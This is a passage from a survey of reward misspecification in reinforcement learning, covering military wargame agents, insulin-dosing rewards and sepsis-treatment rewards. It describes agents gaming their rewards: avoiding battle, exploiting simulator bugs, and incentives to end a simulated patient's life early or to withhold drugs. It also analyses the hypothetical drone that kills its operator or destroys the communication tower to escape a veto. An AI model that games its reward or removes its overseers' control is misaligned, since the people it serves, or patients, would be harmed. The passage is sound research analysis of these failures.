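The second version used OpSim, a military planning simulator made by Cole Engineering Services. The agent gained 1 point for each enemy unit destroyed and half a point for each one damaged, and lost the same amounts for its own units. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal. In 100 test battles, the agent lost 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 on average, while a rule-based commander written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent sent only its tank and fighting-vehicle companies forward and kept vulnerable units out of the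 fight.

These weights don't fully explain the agent's reward. Goecks and colleagues report an average reward of 195 for blue, far more than 8.4 destroyed units could earn at 1 point each. The simulator probably counted each loss more than once, perhaps at every later step. If so, an early kill was worth much more than a late one, and an officer who saw only the list of weights could not have known this.

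*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study by researchers from the laboratory and Cole Engineering, found the same reluctance to fight that Cannon and Goericke had seen. It reports that rewarding enemy losses and penalizing one's own "can lead to a behavior that avoids engagements". The researchers also included the operation order's objectives in their reward to speed up learning. Units with an assigned location lost points for being away from it, and units without one lost points for moving.

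The team watched videos of the policy at four stages of training. At first the units scattered at random. After 30,000 simulated battles the agent was attacking with Apache helicopters, and after 420,000 it was also calling in artillery. By 950,000 it was sending a tank company along a northern route to avoid detection and attack the enemy's artillery, a move the human plan did not include. In ten test runs, blue destroyed the whole enemy force and reached its objectives. An agent trained on this reward did learn to attack, at least in one scenario against an enemy that followed a fixed plan.

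### Doctrine as a set of rewards

A team from Airbus and the German armed forces warns of the opposite error to avoidance. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) write that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may put killing ahead of avoiding casualties or completing the mission. They propose a separate reward for each objective. An operator gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, such as to move unseen to a certain area, and can change it during the battle. In training, the agent's reward depends on its instruction.

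A narrow reward is probably easier for an officer to check than one formula for every kind of battle. Checking becomes harder again when several objectives apply at once, because Möbius and colleagues then combine the rewards for each using weights. For fixed limits such as no-go areas, they suggest changing the simulation so that the agent can't enter the area, and so can't trade a violation for points elsewhere. In their first implementation, a user selects a priority and the agent adjusts to it. They present this as groundwork for agents that uphold doctrine, though it would be harder to show that an agent does so.

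### Bugs in the simulator

In one of the Army laboratory's early experiments, the agent learned to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The fault was in the simulator, which let the vehicles make a crossing that real ones couldn't, and not in the score, since any reasonable reward for reaching an objective would have favoured the shortcut.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments because they need different repairs. Designers have to change what they reward in the first case, and fix the bug or add the missing constraint in the second. The boundary is fuzzy, but in a wargame a useful first question is whether a real force could do what the agent did. Real troops can avoid a battle or bypass an enemy, so if they shouldn't, designers should re-examine the scoring. If the agent's tanks cross ground that is impassable to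 real tanks, the problem is in the environment.

Goecks and colleagues say that developers often miss such exploits during training and find them only by carefully examining the trained policy afterwards. This makes sense because the reward rises whether the agent is learning tactics or exploiting a bug. They recommend tools for visualising what the agent does. *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (Park, Vindiola and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory's agent found and exploited weaknesses in the design of the wargame engine. The paper says training had an "unexpected but significant role" in strengthening the engine, and proposes using reinforcement learning to test other defence systems during development.

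Developers can test a score in the same way by training an agent, watching how it earns points, and asking an officer whether that behaviour deserves them. This method finds only faults that raise the agent's reward. If a bug made blue's tanks too slow, the agent would work around it, and the developers might not notice. A harmless-looking result can also mean that the agent was too weak or that training stopped too soon. In the Army's scenario, the agent found the northern route only after hundreds of thousands of battles.

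*Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy* (Rood, 2022), another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, explores how a trained agent can also make a wargame fail when it plays the enemy against people. Officers learn little about war from losing to an opponent that drives through impassable ground. Rood proposes applying the Defense Department's existing process of verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks whether developers built a model as specified, validation whether it represents reality well enough for its purpose, and accreditation is official approval for a particular use. Accreditation suits scoring rules well because approving a score for judging officers wouldn't automatically approve it for training agents. Rood's own agents, which he organised in a chain of command, didn't perform well enough for large wargames.

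### Gamebreaker

Dan Javorsek, who also managed the AlphaDogfight Trials, ran DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, which set out in 2020 to find weaknesses in games. Commercial designers try to give each player a reasonable chance of winning. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* describes Gamebreaker as a search for "broken states", in which one player gains an unexpected advantage while staying within the rules. Javorsek hoped that a general method for measuring and changing the balance of commercial games could later be used to create imbalance in the Defense Department's own wargames.

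Northrop Grumman planned to build its agent in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed simulator of air and naval warfare. An agent there might find a new way to combine ship-launched missiles with helicopter-borne sensors. The tactic could succeed because it offers a real advantage, because the data on a missile's range are wrong, or because the victory condition was badly chosen. The researchers couldn't tell which from the number of wins alone, so someone who knew the weapons would have to examine the tactic.

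Northrop Grumman's contract was worth only about $1 million. Breaking Defense reported the programme's plans, but little has been published about which broken states, if any, the teams found. Gamebreaker therefore shows that DARPA took the idea seriously, but not how well the method works.

### The "rogue drone" that nobody simulated

In 2023 a story spread that the US Air Force had trained a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and that the drone had killed its operator for interfering. In the story, after the drone was trained not to attack people, it destroyed the communication towers that carried the operator's orders.

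Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) traces the account to a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

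The reasoning behind the story is sound but limited. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for obeying orders. If 20 sites are in range and the operator forbids attacks on five, the drone earns 150 points by obeying, or 200 by killing the operator and destroying every site. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to 100. The drone can still earn 200 by destroying the communication tower instead, because the designer has penalised only one way of escaping control and still doesn't reward obedience.

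A real agent could learn to attack the operator or the tower only in a simulation with fairly specific features. The operator's veto would have to block the drone's weapons, because otherwise the drone could ignore the order and fire at the missile site anyway. But the drone would also have to be able to fire at the operator or the tower without permission. The simulation would have to let the drone destroy either target and then remove the veto. The agent would also have to do this often enough during training to learn that it raised its score.

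The author of a thought experiment decides how it ends, so the story Hamilton told can show only that a reward of this kind would favour attacking the operator. It isn't evidence that an agent has learned to do so, or of how often one would. A designer could build such a simulation, though, and an agent trained in it might well behave as Hamilton described.

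## Insulin dosing: a clinical risk score that rewarded ending the episode

Several research groups have trained agents to dose insulin using a real clinical risk score, whereas nobody trained an agent on the reward in the drone story. If the risk score is the only reward, the total is highest when the simulated patient's glucose reaches a lethal level immediately, because this ends the episode.

### A score for rating controllers

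People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, so they have to dose it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages their health over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates part of this with a sensor that reads glucose every few minutes, an insulin pump, and a control program that chooses the dose. The usual glucose target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

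Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a control program on 100 virtual patients over four simulated days. To rate it, they adapted an index that their co-author Boris Kovatchev had helped develop, which turns a glucose reading b into a measure of danger. In mg/dL, their version, now known as the Magni risk function, is

risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

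| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 402 |
| 40 | 84 |
| 50 | 56 |
| 70 | 25 |
| 139 | 0 |
| 180 | 3.5 |
| 280 | 25 |
| 400 | 56 |

Magni and colleagues defined the constants by requiring that readings of 70 and 280 both score 25 and that readings of 50 and 400 score the same as each other. The constants above meet both conditions. The function rises faster on the low side because low glucose is the more urgent danger. Patek, Breton and colleagues explain the same asymmetry in Kovatchev's original index by noting that a reading 40 mg/dL below 110 is a significant risk, while one 40 mg/dL above it is no major concern.

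The 2007 trial had some protection against misuse of the score. Magni and colleagues averaged the risks from low and high readings separately, and reported the lowest and highest glucose. Every program also ran for the same four days, so none could improve its score by ending the trial early.

### Why ending the episode pays

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Two of the four authors work in medical departments. Each agent chose an insulin dose every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the Magni risk.

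Risk is never negative, so this reward is never positive, and the agent can gain by ending the episode early. The episode ended if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stays at a risk of 25 forever costs the agent

25 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,500 points

while ending the episode at once costs nothing.

The agent can't end the episode at once because insulin takes time to act, and glucose passes through very risky levels on the way down. If glucose fell steadily from 139 to 10 in an hour, or 12 steps, the discounted risks would add up to about 850 points. That is far less than 2,500, but more than the 650 points from a constant risk of 6.5, the median under the team's finished agents. On these numbers, ending the episode would bring more total reward than continuing for an agent that still controls glucose badly, but not for one that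 has learned to control it well.

The incentive may have been stronger than this. Fox and colleagues define the reward using the sensor's reading, which never goes below 40. The agent would then lose at most 84 points per step while a patient was dying, and about 420 points in total over the same fall, so ending the episode would score better than even the finished agents' control.

To fix this, the team added a penalty of 100,000 for leaving the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. The worst risk within that range is 402, and an agent that kept a patient at that risk forever would lose about 40,000 points, so the penalty is larger than any loss the agent could avoid by ending the episode. This depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.999, the agent would lose about 400,000 points, which is more than the penalty. Fox and colleagues chose the discount factor by testing it together with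 the penalty.

The team used a different fix for agents that had already trained on one virtual patient and were adapting to another. They dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, which makes the reward positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 573 mg/dL. Because episodes in this task can end early, the added constant makes longer episodes worth more than short ones. It wouldn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. The team found that dropping the penalty also made total rewards more consistent during training, presumably because an occasional loss of 100,000 no longer outweighed the ordinary rewards.

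### Did any agent learn to do this?

Fox and colleagues write that their reward alone "could lead to dangerous behavior", and they argue this from the reward's sign. They don't describe an agent that learned to end episodes, or say which of the four authors noticed the problem.

The paper's closest test of this is a comparison on six virtual patients. Test runs ended in "catastrophic failure," with glucose below 5 mg/dL, 4.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 0.2 percent with it. The penalty helped, but an agent that had learned to end episodes would probably do so in nearly every run, so the 4.2 percent rate looks more like occasional overdosing.

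But the comparison could easily have missed the behaviour. The team normally saved many versions of each agent during training and discarded those that let glucose fall below 30 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL in a validation run. A version that had learned to end episodes would have failed this check and never reached the final test.

This filter did a great deal of work even with the penalty in place. When the team simply tested the last version of each agent, almost half the runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they picked the version with the lowest average risk, nearly a fifth still did. Requiring glucose to stay above 30 in validation as well cut the rate to 0.07 percent. Average risk was therefore a poor guide to rare disasters, even for choosing between agents that had all trained on it. (The simulated patients never ate in response to low glucose, as real ones do, so some of these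 failures would be avoidable in life.)

An expert who watched a few playbacks, as Lockheed Martin's reviewers did, could easily have missed the rarer failures. The adapted agents failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but the first five sets of test conditions, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time, contained no failures. By contrast, the sign of the reward is clear from the formula if the reader considers what happens when an episode ends.

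### Later versions of the penalty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) used the same function and the same penalty of 100,000, so that the agent would not "purposefully terminate" the simulation to avoid future negative rewards. This paper, too, explains the reason for the penalty but does not report an agent ending the simulation for that purpose.

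*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses Kovatchev's index instead, with a penalty of 15,000 for any step that leads to a predicted glucose of 39 mg/dL or lower. Kovatchev's index reaches about 100 at 600 mg/dL. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stayed at that level would accumulate about 10,000 points, so the smaller penalty would still exceed the total for staying at any high glucose level up to 600 mg/dL.

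The testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, January 2026) bases the penalty for ending an episode early on the time left. It simulates one day at a time in 288 five-minute steps. If glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, the episode ends and the agent loses 2 points for every remaining step, up to 576 points if the simulated patient dies at the start of the day.

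This design is more efficient, since an agent near the end of the day has little left to gain by stopping. It also works for almost all glucose levels. For an agent that does nothing, the largest regular loss is 0.005 points for each mg/dL above 180. That loss exceeds 2 points per step only when glucose is above 580 mg/dL, just short of the upper limit.

However, the penalty now reflects the incentive to end the episode rather than the harm of a death. A death ten steps before midnight incurs a penalty of 20 points. Kwon and colleagues partly make up for this by forecasting glucose over the next two hours and penalising a dose that raises the predicted risk. The simulator also blocks large insulin doses (boluses) when the sensor reads below 70. A second loophole may remain, because the training algorithms must keep a separate running total of risk under a limit, and ending the episode early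 would hold that total down unless the penalty counts towards it.

### Errors in the published formula

Researchers who reuse the Magni function usually copy it from an earlier paper, and it has changed on the way. Emerson and colleagues print the version given above, and their code, *offline glucose*, computes the same thing. Fox and colleagues print 3.35506 where the first constant should be 3.5506, probably because somebody typed an extra 3. They also leave the last constant outside the inner brackets:

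10 × (3.35506 × (ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)²

With the brackets corrected, the extra digit only lowers every risk by 11 percent, which doesn't change the ranking of policies unless the reward has other terms, such as a fixed penalty. The bracket error is much more serious because the formula as printed gives its lowest risk at a glucose level of 3.2 mg/dL, which is lethal, and an agent would earn more reward the closer it pushed glucose to the cut-off of 10 mg/dL.

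The team's code can't have used this formula, because the formula gives at least 383 for every reading the sensor can produce, while Fox and colleagues state that 70 and 280 both score 25 and report median risks around 6.5. The mistake is almost certainly confined to the text, and MLD3's *RL4BG* (2020), the public release of their code, may well have the correct formula. But a researcher who works from the paper alone would write a dangerous reward. *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023) prints the same constant and brackets for its own reward, which may also be an error only in the text.

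Other copies of the formula contain different errors. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* misprints a constant as 3.35506 and leaves a bracket unclosed. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) has the right constants and brackets but gives the risk as the reward without a minus sign, so the best policy under the printed formula would be the most dangerous one. The code probably has the minus sign, since the same passage describes the function as encouraging healthy glucose.

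*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the constant as 3.35506 and gives glucose in mmol/L, a unit equal to 18 mg/dL. The effect on the reward depends on where the brackets go in the formula. With the correct brackets, risk is lowest at a reading of 139, whatever the unit, and 139 mmol/L is about 2,500 mg/dL. If the constants were also correct, a healthy 7.7 mmol/L would score a risk of 493 and a dangerously high 20 mmol/L only 211, so an agent would do better by withholding insulin. With the brackets that Fox and colleagues print, the bracket error partly offsets the unit error, and risk is lowest at 3.2 mmol/L, or 57 mg/dL, which is too low but far from lethal. However, the code may have used mg/dL, with only the label wrong.

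The table compares the printed versions, all read in mg/dL. L stands for (ln b)^0.8353, and each formula is 10 times the square of the expression shown.

| Where it appears | Expression | Risk at 70 | Risk at 280 | Lowest risk at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues; *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (no minus sign in the reward) | 3.5506 × (L − 3.7932) | 25 | 25 | 139 |
| *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, with the open bracket closed at the end | 3.35506 × (L − 3.7932) | 22 | 22 | 139 |
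| Fox and colleagues; *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* | 3.35506 × L − 3.7932 | 553 | 1,087 | 3.2 |

Some differences are deliberate. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues use the same form with the constants 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156 in their 2008 conference paper, *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*. This version is lowest near 126 mg/dL and assigns a higher risk to 280 mg/dL (36) than to 70 mg/dL (24). A researcher who looks up "the Magni risk" could therefore find two correct but different functions.

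The formula for Kovatchev's index also varies between papers. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) multiplies the squared term by 15.09, while the usual form multiplies it by 10 × 1.509², or 22.8. Someone seems to have moved the 1.509 outside the square without squaring it, which changes only the scale of the index.

Anyone with a calculator could catch the wrong brackets or units by computing the risk at 70, 139 and 280 mg/dL. A physician with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could see that 139 should be the safest of the three.

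### What the score leaves out

A correctly copied risk function can still conflict with a patient's interests. A constant 200 mg/dL is above the target range and, over years, bad for health, but its risk score is only 6.8, close to the median of 6.5 that Fox and colleagues report for their finished agents. Their agents accepted slightly more high glucose in exchange for fewer lows. Compared with a standard controller, they cut the median time below 70 mg/dL from 2.0 to 0.7 percent, while the time above 180 rose from 24.7 to 26.2 percent. Many physicians would accept that trade-off. But the constants that favor it come from a paper whose trial lasted four days, and Magni and colleagues had changed them from the published values to suit the rating of controllers.

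Time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180, is the obvious alternative, and clinicians already use it. As a reward it has the opposite weakness, because 181 counts the same as 400. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) tested such a reward and found that agents sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. The study also compared several rewards with clinical measures day by day, and the Magni function was among those that tracked time in range and time below range least well. Fox and colleagues had also tried time in range and found that the Magni function led to less hypoglycaemia. Both results can be true, because time below range measures how long glucose was low and ignores how low it went. Tejedor Hernandez and Myhre, in *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, found that changing the reward could dramatically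 alter the outcome of training.

A single number also doesn't show which danger produced it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls the glucose reward hard to define because avoiding high glucose conflicts with avoiding low glucose, and it adds a second reward that penalises only low glucose. In its simulations, mealtime doses that were too large scored badly on both rewards. Doses that were too small scored badly on the main reward but almost perfectly on the second, so comparing the two rewards shows whether doses are too large or too small. Magni and colleagues had separated the two risks in the same way.

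The risk function also leaves out the cost of treatment. Fox and colleagues warn that their agents might use too much insulin because nothing penalises it. Pan and colleagues, who also ran the highway-merging experiment, included a reward with this omission among their nine flawed rewards. They trained agents to reduce glucose risk but took the patient's expected costs as the true goal, because poorer patients may prefer a cheaper treatment to the safest one. Agents that were better at reducing risk did worse on cost. Whether the omission is a flaw depends on the patient, since someone with good insurance might well consider the risk score the true goal.

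In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan reversed the roles, using a reward that favoured cheap treatment as the proxy and low health risk as the true goal. They define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as one that copies existing practice. It occurs when the proxy correlates with the true goal under that policy, but training on the proxy makes the true outcome worse than under the reference policy. To prevent this, they penalise the agent for moving too far from the reference policy.

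Kwon and colleagues checked a new glucose reward by plotting it against time in range for their trained agents. The two rose together, which they took as confirmation that the reward promotes good control and doesn't exploit quirks of the simulator. The correlation is useful evidence about those agents, but a stronger agent could still find a policy that earns high reward without a correspondingly high time in range.

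Some recent rewards include more of a patient's daily life. *GUIDE* (2026) adds terms for the timing and consistency of meals and insulin, and sets upper and lower bounds on each to prevent "reward exploitation". The bounds stop an agent from collecting too much reward from one easy habit, but someone still has to choose how much each habit counts. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* aims to let patients express their own goals by scoring stretches of glucose data from −1 (strongly opposed to the goal) to +1 (strongly in agreement with it). In its experiments, the scores came from functions the researchers wrote to represent what patients might want, rather than from patients.

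## Sepsis treatment: survival and organ-failure scores as rewards

No simulator of sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, is as good as the one for insulin dosing, so most researchers train agents on the records of past patients. The reward is usually survival, a score of organ failure, or both. The organ-failure score counts the drugs a patient receives as well as the patient's condition, so an agent can improve it by withholding those drugs.

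Sepsis often lowers blood pressure so far that organs get too little blood. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure, most commonly norepinephrine). Too little treatment can lead to organ failure and death, but excess fluid also damages organs, and very high blood pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still don't know the best doses. In most studies, the agent chooses one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors every four hours, which gives 25 possible combinations.

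### Learning without treating anyone

The agent estimates from the records what followed each choice of doses for each kind of patient, then recommends the choice with the highest estimated total reward. This policy never treats patients, so nobody can watch what it would do to them, whereas Lockheed Martin's reviewers could watch their agents fly.

Developers instead estimate the policy's value from patients whose doctors happened to make the choices the agent would have made, which can leave little evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a test set of 3,855 patients, doctors had followed the learned policy throughout for only 25 on average. Those patients also had unusually short stays, of 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for the whole group.

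These estimates use the same reward as training. If the reward favours a harmful practice, a policy that adopts the practice will get a high estimate, and because no patients have been treated under the policy, there are no outcomes to reveal the error. A physician can still inspect the recommended doses, but when the best dose is unknown, an unusual recommendation could be a mistake or an improvement.

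### The AI Clinician and survival

The best-known agent of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, and the agent learned one recommendation for each. It earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, lost 100 if not, and received no reward before the end of the patient's record.

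With this reward, nobody has to decide how to weigh one vital sign against another. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argue that survival is what matters to patients and that short-term targets can mislead. They cite studies in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They write that experienced clinicians often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

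*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes survival rewards as simpler and "less prone to misspecification" than organ-failure rewards. With survival rewards, however, the agent gets a single number for a stay with up to 20 decisions, so it needs far more data to learn which decisions helped.

Survival is still a proxy in some respects. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) describe a man with advanced lung cancer who, with his family and doctors, decided against further aggressive treatment. The reward counts his death as a failure, although his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) object to the 90-day limit because an agent can't control what happens long after a patient leaves intensive care. The survival reward they use for comparison counts only deaths before discharge. This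 avoids penalizing the agent for later deaths it couldn't prevent, but it also removes any penalty for a treatment whose harm appears after discharge.

Discounting makes survival worth more the sooner a patient leaves, an incentive that a physician might not expect. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for each four-hour block, so survival is worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or 51 points, after 13 blocks and 70 points after seven. By one of their estimates, the learned policy was worth about 70 points, more than any policy could earn with stays of average length, even if nobody died. Reaching that value would require patients to leave much sooner as well as survive.

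### Faults in the reward and faults in the data

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored better than what doctors had done. Komorowski and colleagues explained in a reply that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received neither treatment, and they were the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same effect in their own tests. The fault lies in the evaluation, since any reward based on survival would have produced this effect.

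Gottesman and colleagues also found that agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records contain almost no examples of what happens without treatment, the agents rated this rarely tried option as potentially better. A better reward wouldn't fix this problem, which comes from gaps in the data.

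One real question in the critique was whether the reward should include short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agree that avoiding it matters, but reply that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets. Physicians could reasonably take either side. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking them, before adding a short-term goal to a reward, whether meeting it is likely to improve survival.

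Ji and colleagues, who include a physician, looked for faults in the AI Clinician by reading individual cases. They rebuilt it from its public code and picked out patients for whom it gave surprisingly aggressive advice or predicted surprisingly good outcomes. They then used the agent's model to simulate what would happen to these patients and compared the results with the medical record.

One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her group 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, but the agent recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. The agent's choice had the higher survival rate, but only six patients in the group had received it. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who got the usual treatment.

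The simulated patients also left intensive care too early. The records stopped after 20 blocks, and the AI Clinician's developers attached the 90-day outcome there, as if every remaining patient had been discharged or died. The model therefore learned that even critically ill patients might leave at any moment. Among simulated patients who left and survived, 53 percent were still on vasopressors, compared with 5 percent in the records. This data-processing fault also changes the timing of the reward, and discounting makes early discharge look even better.

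Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model by comparing averages. It predicted a mean record length of 14.5 blocks, and the true mean was 14.4. Ji and colleagues compared the full range of lengths and found that the model produced far too many short stays, an error that did not show in the average.

### The SOFA score

Many researchers have tried to give the agent more frequent feedback by using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, trace it to a 1994 consensus meeting. Its developers wanted to describe organ failure over time in groups of patients or even individuals. The score gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, brain, heart and circulation, liver, blood clotting and kidneys), so the worst possible total is 24.

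The score for heart and circulation depends partly on treatment. In the table, mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and norepinephrine doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Patient's situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure above 70, no drug | 0 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 70, no drug | 1 |
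| Low-dose dopamine, or any dose of dobutamine | 2 |
| Norepinephrine up to 0.1 | 3 |
| Norepinephrine above 0.1 | 4 |

If several rows apply, the patient gets the highest of their scores. A patient with a dangerously low blood pressure of 45 and no drug therefore gets 1 point, while a patient whose pressure is kept at a safe 75 by norepinephrine gets 3 or 4.

This makes sense for describing patients, because doctors give more of the drug to people who need more help. In Deveci, Boran and colleagues (2026), *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, 84 percent of the patients who died in intensive care had needed vasopressors, compared with 21 percent of the survivors. But the dose indicates how sick a patient is only if doctors treat to similar blood pressure targets. Lambden and colleagues warn that these targets can confound the score, though trials can still compare groups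 that use the same target. An agent that chooses the dose itself doesn't have to follow a shared target, so it can lower the score by stopping the drug even if the patient hasn't improved.

### What stopping the drug earns

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined SOFA with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Their reward for each four-hour step is

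−0.025 (only if SOFA is unchanged and above 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the lactate term can't exceed 2 points either way. The agent also gets 15 points at the end if the patient survives intensive care and loses 15 if not. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and chose ones that kept the intermediate rewards from outweighing the reward for survival.

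Suppose a patient receives norepinephrine at 0.15, which keeps the mean pressure at 72. The next table shows the reward for one step, assuming that the team used standard SOFA scoring and recorded lactate in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and that the other organ scores don't change.

| What happens | Circulation points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drug continues, lactate steady | 4 → 4 | −0.03 |
| Drug stops, pressure falls to 50, lactate steady | 4 → 1 | +0.38 |
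| Drug stops, pressure falls to 50, lactate rises by 0.5 | 4 → 1 | −0.55 |

If lactate stays steady, stopping the drug gives the agent 0.4 more reward points than continuing it. Survival and death are 30 reward points apart, so, ignoring discounting, this gain outweighs an increase of up to 1.3 percentage points in the risk of death. The agent also loses 0.375 reward points immediately when it starts the drug for a patient with low blood pressure, because treatment raises the patient's organ-failure score from 1 to 4.

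The lactate term offers considerable protection, since a rise of just 0.2 mmol/L cancels the gain from stopping. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. The protection may come late, though, because hospitals measure lactate much less often than blood pressure.

Scoring changes in SOFA also limits how much the agent can gain by stopping the drug. If it later restarts the drug, the loss cancels the gain. Over a whole stay, only the difference between the first and last SOFA scores counts (apart from the small penalty for unchanged scores), so the agent keeps the gain only if the patient is off the drug when the record ends.

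The rewards for lactate changes don't cancel in this way. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the cap limits the loss to 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four steps, the agent earns 1.52 points per step, or 6.1 in total. The patient's lactate is back at its starting level, but the agent is about 4 points ahead, much as the boat in CoastRunners gained points by circling. An agent that controls only fluids and vasopressors may not be able to produce this pattern deliberately, but the formula still rewards a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery.

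Both incentives are inferences from the formula, and Raghu and colleagues don't report an agent that exploited either. Their agent gave vasopressors sparingly, which they count in its favour because physicians did the same. But the SOFA term also favours low doses, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the reward is sound. At the highest SOFA scores, the agent's choices differed from the physicians', and Raghu and colleagues advise against relying on it there. They attribute this to a shortage of data, which is plausible, but their results can't show whether the reward also contributed.

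### Later rewards based on SOFA

Rewards based on SOFA alone have no lactate term to limit the gain from stopping the drug. The reward in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) is a weighted sum of the change in SOFA and tanh(SOFA − 6), which is centered on 6 because deaths rise sharply above that score. The second term depends on the current score, so if stopping a drug lowers a patient's score from 8 to 5, the agent benefits at every later step until the other organs deteriorate enough to push the score back up.

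*TECM* (2025) calls SOFA too crude for a reward, since platelet counts of 102 and 149 score the same while 99 scores a point worse. It replaces the steps with smooth curves, which give the agent finer feedback, but where the score is based on drug doses, the agent can still change it by changing the dose. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) treats changes in SOFA as a separate signal alongside a reward of plus or minus 100 for 90-day survival, which at least makes it possible to see when the two disagree.

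The incentive to withhold vasopressors is stronger in the simulator that *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) introduces for comparing training methods. Its sepsis reward is the negative of the SOFA score, minus a further penalty for vasopressors. The score's circulation component depends only on vasopressor dose. Blood pressure is neither in the reward nor among the six measurements that describe the patient, so the agent can't detect low pressure and isn't penalized for it.

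In the simulator's hand-written equations, vasopressors only raise lactate and reduce urine output, with no benefit that might have led the simulator to penalise withholding them. Any benefit would have to come from a neural network that corrects the equations using each patient's record. That network might well learn that vasopressors do harm, since sicker patients receive more of them.

Wang and colleagues note that the score "depends on the treatment action as well as on the patient state", but present this as following the clinical definition, not as a problem. They caution that the simulator is for comparing algorithms, not for predicting the effects of real treatment. Even so, a method could rank highly on this benchmark because it is good at avoiding vasopressors.

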